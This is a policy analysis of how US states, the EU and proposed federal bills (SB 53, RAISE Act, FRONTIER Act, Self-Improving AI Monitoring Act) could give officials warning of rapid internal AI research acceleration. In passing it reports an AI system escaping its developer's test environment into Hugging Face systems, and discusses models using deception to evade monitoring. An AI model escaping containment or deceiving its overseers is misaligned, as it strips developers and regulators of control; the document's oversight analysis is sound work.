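OpenAI concedes in its plan that evaluations tied to deployment may not give governments enough visibility, and proposes adding periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI that speeds up AI development. The assessors would send their findings to CAISI, and developers would share some of their own measurements.

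This part of the blueprint would do the most to reveal an internal takeoff, but OpenAI leaves much of it open, including how often the assessments would take place. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and that the certified assessors don't yet exist. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently.

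A small change of wording would extend the main evaluation to internal use. Instead of "before public release", a law could require evaluation "before public release or widespread internal use, whichever comes first". The thresholds the blueprint proposes for re-evaluating later versions of a model could also apply to versions that only employees use. The reporting duty it proposes for safety incidents covers "deployed models", a term the law could define to include models in internal use.

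Legislators would then have to define "widespread". They could use the number of employees with access, the share of computing power that the model uses, or whether it is allowed to change training code. They would also have to decide whether the company must wait for testing. Waiting would be safer, but it would delay the company's research whenever CAISI fell behind. A lighter rule would require notice on the first day of internal use and allow testing to follow. If testing, understanding and action took 30 days in total, as in the example above, this rule would be just fast enough for a 30-day takeoff that began that day.

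The wording could also follow Anthropic's framework, under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they serve to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". An independent evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models, whether or not the developer plans to release them. Anthropic also sets out options for letting a government agency block dangerous deployments, a power that OpenAI's plan rules out.

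The reports' weakness is the long interval between them. If filing, understanding and acting on a report again took 30 days in total, reports every 180 days would give timely warning of a 90-day takeoff only a third of the time, and of a 60-day takeoff about 17% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates.

### Candour and compulsion

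Supporters of voluntary access can point out that developers have already given CAISI models without their usual safeguards and let it test some that weren't publicly available. A company that trusts the testers can also tell them about odd behaviour it doesn't yet understand. If the law required access, the company's lawyers might prefer to supply only what the statute lists, since anything more could become evidence against it.

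Voluntary agreements are also easier to change than laws. CAISI renegotiated its first two in less than two years. Khan points to cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law on incident reporting in 2022 and officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident four years later. A law on internal AI use could be delayed in the same way while the technology kept changing.

But the evidence of candour comes from models that companies chose to submit, so it can't show what they held back. Companies also have little to lose by cooperating when a model is about to go on sale, because customers and rivals will soon discover its abilities anyway. They would have more to lose during an internal takeoff, when a company might have a secret lead to protect and might expect officials to intervene. The company could then stop sharing without breaking any law, and officials might not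 notice.

Companies could also lose trust in the testers. PBS News reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company might share less with technical staff if it expected political staff to read the results.

The administration has so far kept to the voluntary approach. In September 2026 it signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. OpenAI, by contrast, argues in its blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

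Mandatory disclosure can also be combined with voluntary testing. A law could require each frontier developer to disclose a few basic facts, such as the existence of a new model, when employees began using it and whether it does AI research. More intensive work, including tests without safeguards and discussion of puzzling results, could remain voluntary. Companies would have little room to interpret such a narrow duty in their own favour, and CAISI would at least know which models to ask about.

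## State and EU rules on reporting internal use

California, New York and the European Union go further than the federal programmes by requiring developers to report some risks and incidents involving models in internal use. In the two states, the requirement applies whether or not a company plans to release the model. But neither state requires a company to tell officials when its employees start using a new model.

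### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

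Every three months, these companies must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their own use of frontier models and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company may choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, without needing its approval. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal where companies file these summaries and incident reports.

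The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. They must summarise the assessments they make, but the duty to make any is indirect. It comes from a clause that requires them to publish and comply with a safety framework, which must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't include rapid progress in AI research, so a company would have to mention such progress only if it had concluded that the progress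 raised one of these risks.

The framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity, because the threshold could depend on how long employees use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output. The word appears only in the clause on frameworks, however, and the quarterly summary covers any amount of internal use, so a company could not skip the summary by arguing that its use was not extensive. But it could use that argument to put off the review that should come before extensive use, and then it might have no new assessment to summarise.

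Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
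- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a company must report even if it causes no harm. If thieves copied an unreleased model, the company would have nothing to report until someone was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and they replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with the confidential summaries.

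The Office of Emergency Services must review companies' incident reports, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, which another clause restricts to staff with a specific need to know. An official who read an alarming summary would have no clear authority to show it to CAISI.

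### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the text that legislators had passed in 2025 and brought the law closer to California's. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), includes the internal-use duties: the quarterly summary, the same four kinds of incident and the same framework clauses, including the undefined term "extensively".

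New York is stricter than California on several points. A company that wants a different reporting schedule needs the state's agreement. It must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's deadline runs from discovery.

State officials may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

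Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They give their names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and renew the filing every two years or when the information materially changes. They don't have to list their models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began accepting registrations on November 10.

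EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies the new office in charge as DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office made its first full-time hire only in September.

The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A model that runs on servers elsewhere and has only Californian users might not be covered, but it could be if even one team used it from a New York office.

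### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A Code of Practice, approved in 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. The table shows when its three main reporting duties begin, drawing on Kwon and Casper and, for the incident deadlines, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

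| Duty | When it applies | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Before release, since signatories must assess risk over a model's whole lifecycle | A high-level description of the company's processes |
| Model report | When the company places the model on the market | Detailed evaluation results, and an account of how the company has used the model, including to develop other models |
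| Serious-incident report | At any stage, even if the company never releases the model | Notice within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The Commission therefore gets the least detail while a model is still internal. The model report may describe months of internal use, but only after that use has happened. EU incident reporting is broader than the two states' because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so a theft of model weights could qualify before anyone is hurt.

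Once a model is on the market, its provider must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples include access to new tools and an increase in inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. If a company used thousands of copies of a model already on sale to do AI research, it might have to file an update, which neither state law would require. But the company itself judges whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", which is when the duty applies.

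It is less clear whether the Code applies to a model that a company never sells. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use", so on this reading the rules would cover most internal models with tools and permissions.

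The same recital weakens this argument by excluding a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that automated research fits this exception, and the Commission could answer that research on the next product is essential to that product. The Commission seems to have the better argument when the research leads to a model for sale, but a weaker one when the company keeps the results to itself, as it might in an internal takeoff.

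### Three gaps

Before New York finalised its law, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the oversight of internal use: the scope is unclear, compliance checks happen at fixed times while systems change continuously, and regulators cannot know which systems exist. All three gaps remain, though the scope problem has changed.

The compute threshold now seems a more serious scope problem than the word "extensively". Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below this threshold. A company could leave such models out of its summaries even if they did much of its research. California's Department of Technology is taking public input through an online form and must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, but only legislators can make them.

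Neither state has fixed the timing gap, which Kwon and Casper illustrate with a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily, adding tools and new tasks throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

Kwon and Casper suggest, among other remedies, new obligations for any model whose cumulative inference compute exceeds a threshold. A threshold would be harder to game than a definition of "extensive" use, and it would cover a company running many copies of one model. They acknowledge that it may not track risk directly. An efficient model could do a lot of research before reaching the threshold, while a mediocre one could reach it by answering routine questions.

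New York's register does little about the third gap, because officials already know who the few frontier developers are but don't have a list of the models each company is using. Kwon and Casper point out that a power to demand documents is of little use to regulators who don't know which documents to ask for. Both states also accept summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summaries.

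New York could narrow this gap without a new statute, because the Act lets its office adopt further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could require each registered company to list the models it uses internally and the date employees began using each one.

### What developers could disclose

The state laws barely specify what a summary should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures and discuss the risks of making them.

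| Category | Main disclosures | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Where internal models surpass public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; share of internal inference compute that goes to internal models | Rivals learn about research strategy or a new training run, and may speed up in response |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training pipelines that human experts review | Rivals learn valuable methods; high autonomy attracts criticism |
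| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or misaligned models, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond | Weak procedures embarrass the company; managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose; rivals may use one company's low standards to excuse their own |

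Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these risks by publishing a general account and giving the details in confidence to regulators or trusted outsiders. Because the state summaries are already confidential, concerns about rivals and bad publicity are weaker reasons not to make them more detailed. The summaries could still leak, and a company may still worry about what regulators will think of its practices.

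For companies that can't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four items: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training pipelines that experts review. They chose these items because disclosing them offers significant benefits at little cost or risk to companies. The items are less suitable for detecting a takeoff, because a company's safeguards and monitoring plans could stay the same while its research accelerated. The share of inference compute going to internal models would probably be more revealing, as would the length of the tasks they perform, which Charnock and colleagues considered but ranked lower.

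Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in internal use. They leave the definition of "significant" to future work. One option they discuss is to count any change that invalidates the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe.

### Two summaries of the same quarter

Suppose a company's research accelerates sharply between July and September. A summary that revealed this might contain the following, with invented figures:

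1. **Models.** Employees use two frontier models. One is unreleased and went into internal use on August 3.
2. **Capabilities.** The unreleased model completes 70% of the company's research test tasks, compared with 35% for its best public model.
3. **Compute.** AI-led research took 10% of research compute in July, 20% in August and 60% in September.
4. **Autonomy.** The typical research task now runs for three days without human steering, up from four hours in July.
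5. **Review.** Experts checked 80% of changes to training code in July and 25% in September.
6. **Pace.** The company estimates that it made nine months of progress, at last year's rate, in three months.

The monthly figures are important because they show how quickly AI-led research's share of compute was rising. A quarterly average would have shown only 30%.

For the same quarter, the company could instead write that it had assessed the risks of weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and loss of control under its published framework. It could add that it considered its safeguards adequate, had discovered no critical safety incidents and would repeat the assessment next quarter. This report might be true and would probably satisfy both state laws. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good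 faith. Because neither law requires the research figures, officials would struggle to show that leaving them out was misleading.

### How much warning the deadlines give

The table applies the rule for warning in time, again allowing 5 days to understand a report and 15 to act. For summaries, it allows 10 days for filing, which is a guess because neither state sets a deadline after the quarter ends. The six-month column assumes a company in California chose a longer schedule. For incidents, the table shows how many days the company has, from the start of a takeoff, to discover an incident for the warning to be in time.

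| Length of takeoff | Chance with quarterly summary | Chance with six-month summary | Days to discover: California (15-day deadline) | Days to discover: New York (72 hours) | Days to discover: imminent danger (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | Always too late | 7 | 9 |
| 60 days | 33% | 17% | 25 | 37 | 39 |
| 90 days | 67% | 33% | 55 | 67 | 69 |
| 180 days | 1 | 83% | 145 | 157 | 159 |

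The EU's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is 2 days, which would leave 8 days to discover the incident in a 30-day takeoff. Its longest deadline is the same as California's.

The chances for summaries assume that companies write the informative kind and that the office receiving a summary can act on it. If New York took 10 days to pass a summary to a federal agency, the chance of a timely warning of a 60-day takeoff would fall from 33% to 22%.

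Under either state law, a sudden jump in capability, however large, triggers the incident deadlines only if it leads to harm or to deception of the kind the law describes. If the models behaved well and nobody got hurt, an entire takeoff could happen without any of these deadlines applying. Deception could trigger a report earlier, but the developer would first have to notice it, and a more capable model might be better at hiding it.

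Congress may change these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a confidential federal channel for reporting catastrophic risks from internal use. Companies would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The draft's definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm, but the definition leaves out deception by a model. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and the Forum expects this to affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than most other state laws. New York could then lose its 72-hour deadline and its power to require a list of internal models.

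## The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, revised the frontier-model section of their draft and introduced it as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to report regularly to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on risks from internal use. It would also let licensed private verifiers examine the companies' records.

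LegiScan's database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The House had not voted on it by September 17, when none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If both chambers haven't passed the bill by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

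### Who would report, and what

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
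| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; summarise risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier |

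King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company must pass both money tests to enter the top tier. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion, earn nothing and never need a verifier. With no revenue, it would stay out of the middle tier too. A company that kept all its models in-house might be in this position, and would then have to send the government only incident reports. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test.

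Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment of catastrophic risks" from internal use at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another reasonable schedule. The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and, like California's, it leaves out rapid progress in AI research.

In other ways the bill is stricter than California's law. California asks companies to summarise "any" assessment they have made, whereas the federal wording seems to imply that there is one every quarter. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports, and state attorneys general could sign up for copies. A company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, even if the use isn't "extensive".

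The bill forbids companies to "convey a false impression" in the public reports they issue with new models, but not in the confidential summaries. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so the omission matters mainly for summaries that are accurate but leave out important facts.

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

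The bill covers the same four kinds of incident as the California and New York laws: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception that shows increased catastrophic risk. The state laws count unauthorised access and loss of control only if somebody is hurt, but the bill drops that condition. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, on a recent case in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and got into systems it wasn't supposed to reach. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but an escape like this would probably qualify. The company would also have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

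Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. They would give their names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and renew the filing every year. They would pay $10,000 for each day they were unregistered. As in New York, they would not have to list their models.

Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and would also cover any model that scored high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

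### The licensed verifiers

The annual auditor would check only whether a company follows its own framework. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough.

A very large developer would choose its own verifier from those that the Under Secretary had licensed. On request, it would have to give the verifier timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would assess the developer continuously, covering internal use as well as released models. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finished report before officials saw it. A senior member of the verifier's staff would have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

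If new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes to a model led the verifier to determine that its earlier conclusions no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding of imminent risk.

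Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce granted that licence the day it finished the rules, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment. The first regular report might come six months later.

### If a model doubled the pace of research

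Suppose the bill is fully in force. On February 10, employees of a very large developer start using a new model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the company does not plan to release. By March 1, the company's research is moving twice as fast. The model harms and deceives nobody, it stays under control, and nobody steals it.

The table shows when the government would hear from each source if the company files its quarterly summary ten days after the quarter ends and the verifier last reported on January 31. The timing of the supplemental report is based on the verifier seeing internal test results every week and reaching a conclusion on March 15.

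| Source | Would the doubling have to be in it? | When officials would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No incident has occurred | Never |
| Quarterly summary | No, unless the company linked it to a catastrophic risk | April 10 (day 59) |
| Regular verifier report | Only if the verifier thought it material | By July 31 (day 171) |
| Supplemental verifier report | Yes, if it had overturned an earlier conclusion | March 22 (day 40) |
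| Referral to the Secretary | No imminent catastrophic risk has been found | Never |

The bill leaves the company to judge whether the doubling increases catastrophic risk. In the quarterly summary, the company could truthfully report no increase and leave the doubling out. A more candid company might report that people were struggling to review so much AI-led research, which would make a loss of control more likely.

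The verifier is more likely to raise the alarm, but it would first have to learn of the doubling. The bill requires the company to answer the verifier's requests, but not to announce a new internal model. A verifier with a standing request for weekly test results could notice the doubling within days, while one that asked for documents shortly before each six-monthly report might not notice until summer. By then it might also struggle to tell when the change began. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) warned that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but it doesn't require developers to log how fast their research is going.

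The verifier would then need grounds for a supplemental report. It could conclude that safeguards it had approved in January were inadequate for research at twice the speed, though another verifier might disagree. A second ground requires no judgement about risk. After each regular assessment, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response, and the verifier must report within seven days of determining that a statement in this response "is no longer accurate". The Under Secretary may require additional information in these responses, so a regulation could make every very large developer state how much AI was speeding up its research. When the pace doubled, the verifier would have to report the change once it determined that the old figure was wrong.

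Even the supplemental report would leave little time. If officials again needed 20 days to understand it and act, they would finish on day 60, just soon enough for a 60-day takeoff that began when employees started using the model. For a 30-day takeoff, the verifier would have to reach its conclusion within three days of the takeoff's start.

### Burden and state preemption

Supporters' main argument is that the government has no independent source of information. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, which developed the verifier model, argues that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Verifiers with access to company records would change this, at least for the largest companies.

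King adds that Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date, because verifiers could update their methods as the technology changed. King also expects competition to reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers might prefer a lenient one. The bill's main protection against this is that a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. There is an exception if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, which gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find.

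The technology industry has objected to the burden. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The new bill does duplicate some work, because a very large developer would need both an annual auditor and a verifier. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, replies that it covers only a handful of companies and leaves smaller ones alone. Cost is a weak objection for a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The risk of leaked trade secrets is more serious, and the bill addresses it by letting companies impose security rules on verifiers, redact public versions of their reports, and rely on an exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

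The bill's effect on existing state laws is less clear. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. King describes this as a limit on new state rules. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws that states have already passed (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) as the kind the clause is aimed at, so a court might have to decide what "new" means.

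The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the limit on states would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this objection, because Commerce would have 180 days to open its channel for incident reports but the limit on state laws has no such delay. For up to six months, a developer might have no duty to report an incident to any American government. Congress could fix this by delaying the limit until the federal channel opens.

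Supporters reply that the sponsors have already compromised. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the earlier draft's preemption, which applied to state laws on model development in general. The bill is limited to three subjects, leaves states free to regulate how people use AI, and lets state attorneys general sue developers that break the federal rules. These changes won over some critics. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption, but King quotes Bullock as later calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, now endorses the bill, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases.

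The exchange looks favourable for visibility into internal models if the verifiers come into being and the new office can use their reports. Officials would learn about thefts and escapes before anyone was hurt, and an outsider could read the companies' records. In return, New York would probably lose its power to demand a list of internal models. The Under Secretary could set the format of the quarterly summaries, and might use this to ask for research figures, but would have no general power to create new reporting duties. The bill also provides no money for the new office apart from fees to cover the cost of registration. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

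### Notice at a capability threshold

Congress could also adopt a simpler rule requiring a developer to notify the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a model in internal use has crossed a stated capability threshold. The developer would have to report even if nobody had been hurt and nobody had yet decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

Two years before the bill, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made a similar proposal. Developers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities, including deception, hacking, weapons development and long-term planning, to government, independent experts and other participating developers. They would share details of current and upcoming training runs only with government.

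Kolt and colleagues' list of capabilities doesn't mention the ability to do AI research, which fits better with the information they reserve for government because a company would be reluctant to tell its rivals that it had doubled its pace of research. They also ask that officials who receive reports have secure systems, technical skill, the authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have the authority, but the new office would have to build its expertise.

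A law could take its thresholds from the companies. Anthropic's safety policy already has one for compressing two years of AI progress into one, the same doubling as in the example above. The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so Congress could add a duty to notify officials when a model crosses one. Companies might then set their thresholds high or define them vaguely. Alternatively, Commerce could choose the tests, as King suggests for deciding which models the bill covers. Government tests would apply equally to all companies, but officials would have to keep replacing the tests as models improved.

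The law would also have to set how often companies test, because a company can't report a change it hasn't measured. A 30-day takeoff would leave 7 days to discover the crossing, as it would under New York's 72-hour deadline. If the company tests every 30 days, and the first test after the takeoff starts reveals the crossing, the chance of a warning in time is 7 ÷ 30, or about 23%. With weekly tests, the chance rises to 100%. Monthly tests are enough for a 60-day takeoff.

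In the example, a company that measured the doubling on March 1 would have to notify the government by March 4, 18 days before the verifier's supplemental report and more than five weeks before the quarterly summary. But the company might not be sure what it had measured, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. The notice period should therefore start when a company can no longer rule out that it has crossed the threshold. There are few enough frontier developers that officials could handle any false alarms. The law would also need further thresholds, perhaps at four and eight times the original pace, because a single threshold would produce only one notice per company.

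A notice duty relies on the company to test honestly and disclose the result, whereas a verifier can inspect the records itself. The two would work well together. The company would send the first notice, and the verifier would check the notices and any long periods without one. The notice duty could start earlier than verification because it doesn't depend on a market for verifiers, and Congress could apply it to every frontier developer, including those with no revenue.

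## The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and measures of automated research

Requiring AI developers to report when their research speeds up works only if someone measures its speed. In late August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let federal testers ask developers for such measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some of these measurements, which give an idea of what officials would receive.

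### What the bill would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), H.R. 10180, would require the director of NIST to assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. It would also forbid the director to sign a memorandum for testing a frontier model before deployment unless two conditions are met:

- The developer agrees to disclose, on request, how far it used AI in the research behind that model.
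- The test covers the model's own ability to do AI research.

The bill gives three examples of what officials might request: a metric the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did "without human review", and the method behind that estimate. The bill's text names only NIST's director, but *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, assigns the monitoring to CAISI, NIST's testing centre.

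These conditions bind only the government. A developer that disliked them could refuse to sign an agreement, and NIST would then lose both the test and the figures. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) presents the bill's voluntary participation and lack of new mandates as strengths. The five developers that already have testing agreements might not face the new terms until they renegotiate.

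The bill's bigger weakness as a source of warnings is timing. It sets no deadline or reporting interval. Officials could ask only while evaluating a model, and the answer would describe how the company built that model, so most of the information would be months old. If a company used a model only internally and never offered it for testing, officials would never get a chance to ask.

The bill would still improve on current practice. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Under the bill, officials could at least ask each developer the same questions and see how it arrived at its answers. PRIA's legislation tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, records no votes on the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire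 with this Congress in January if it does not pass.

### Pacing the Frontier

Whitesides describes the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as having the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

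*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company.

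The signatories work for competing companies, and many can see models that the public can't, so their concern is worth taking seriously. The bill meets only a small part of their request, because it is domestic and deals with information rather than slowing research. But governments could hardly control the pace of automated research without knowing how fast it was moving. The sponsors also point to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and, as MeriTalk reports, got into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. According to Whitesides' office, no federal agency had advance visibility into it.

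### OpenAI's count of completed tasks

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

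| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Officials would want to know about this kind of change, because agents that can work alone for longer need fewer people to direct them.

Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages do not show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall rate would be 52%. If they switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% even if the agents did not improve. The average could also fall while agents improved, if researchers gave them harder work. Officials would therefore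 need the rate for each kind of task as well as the overall rate.

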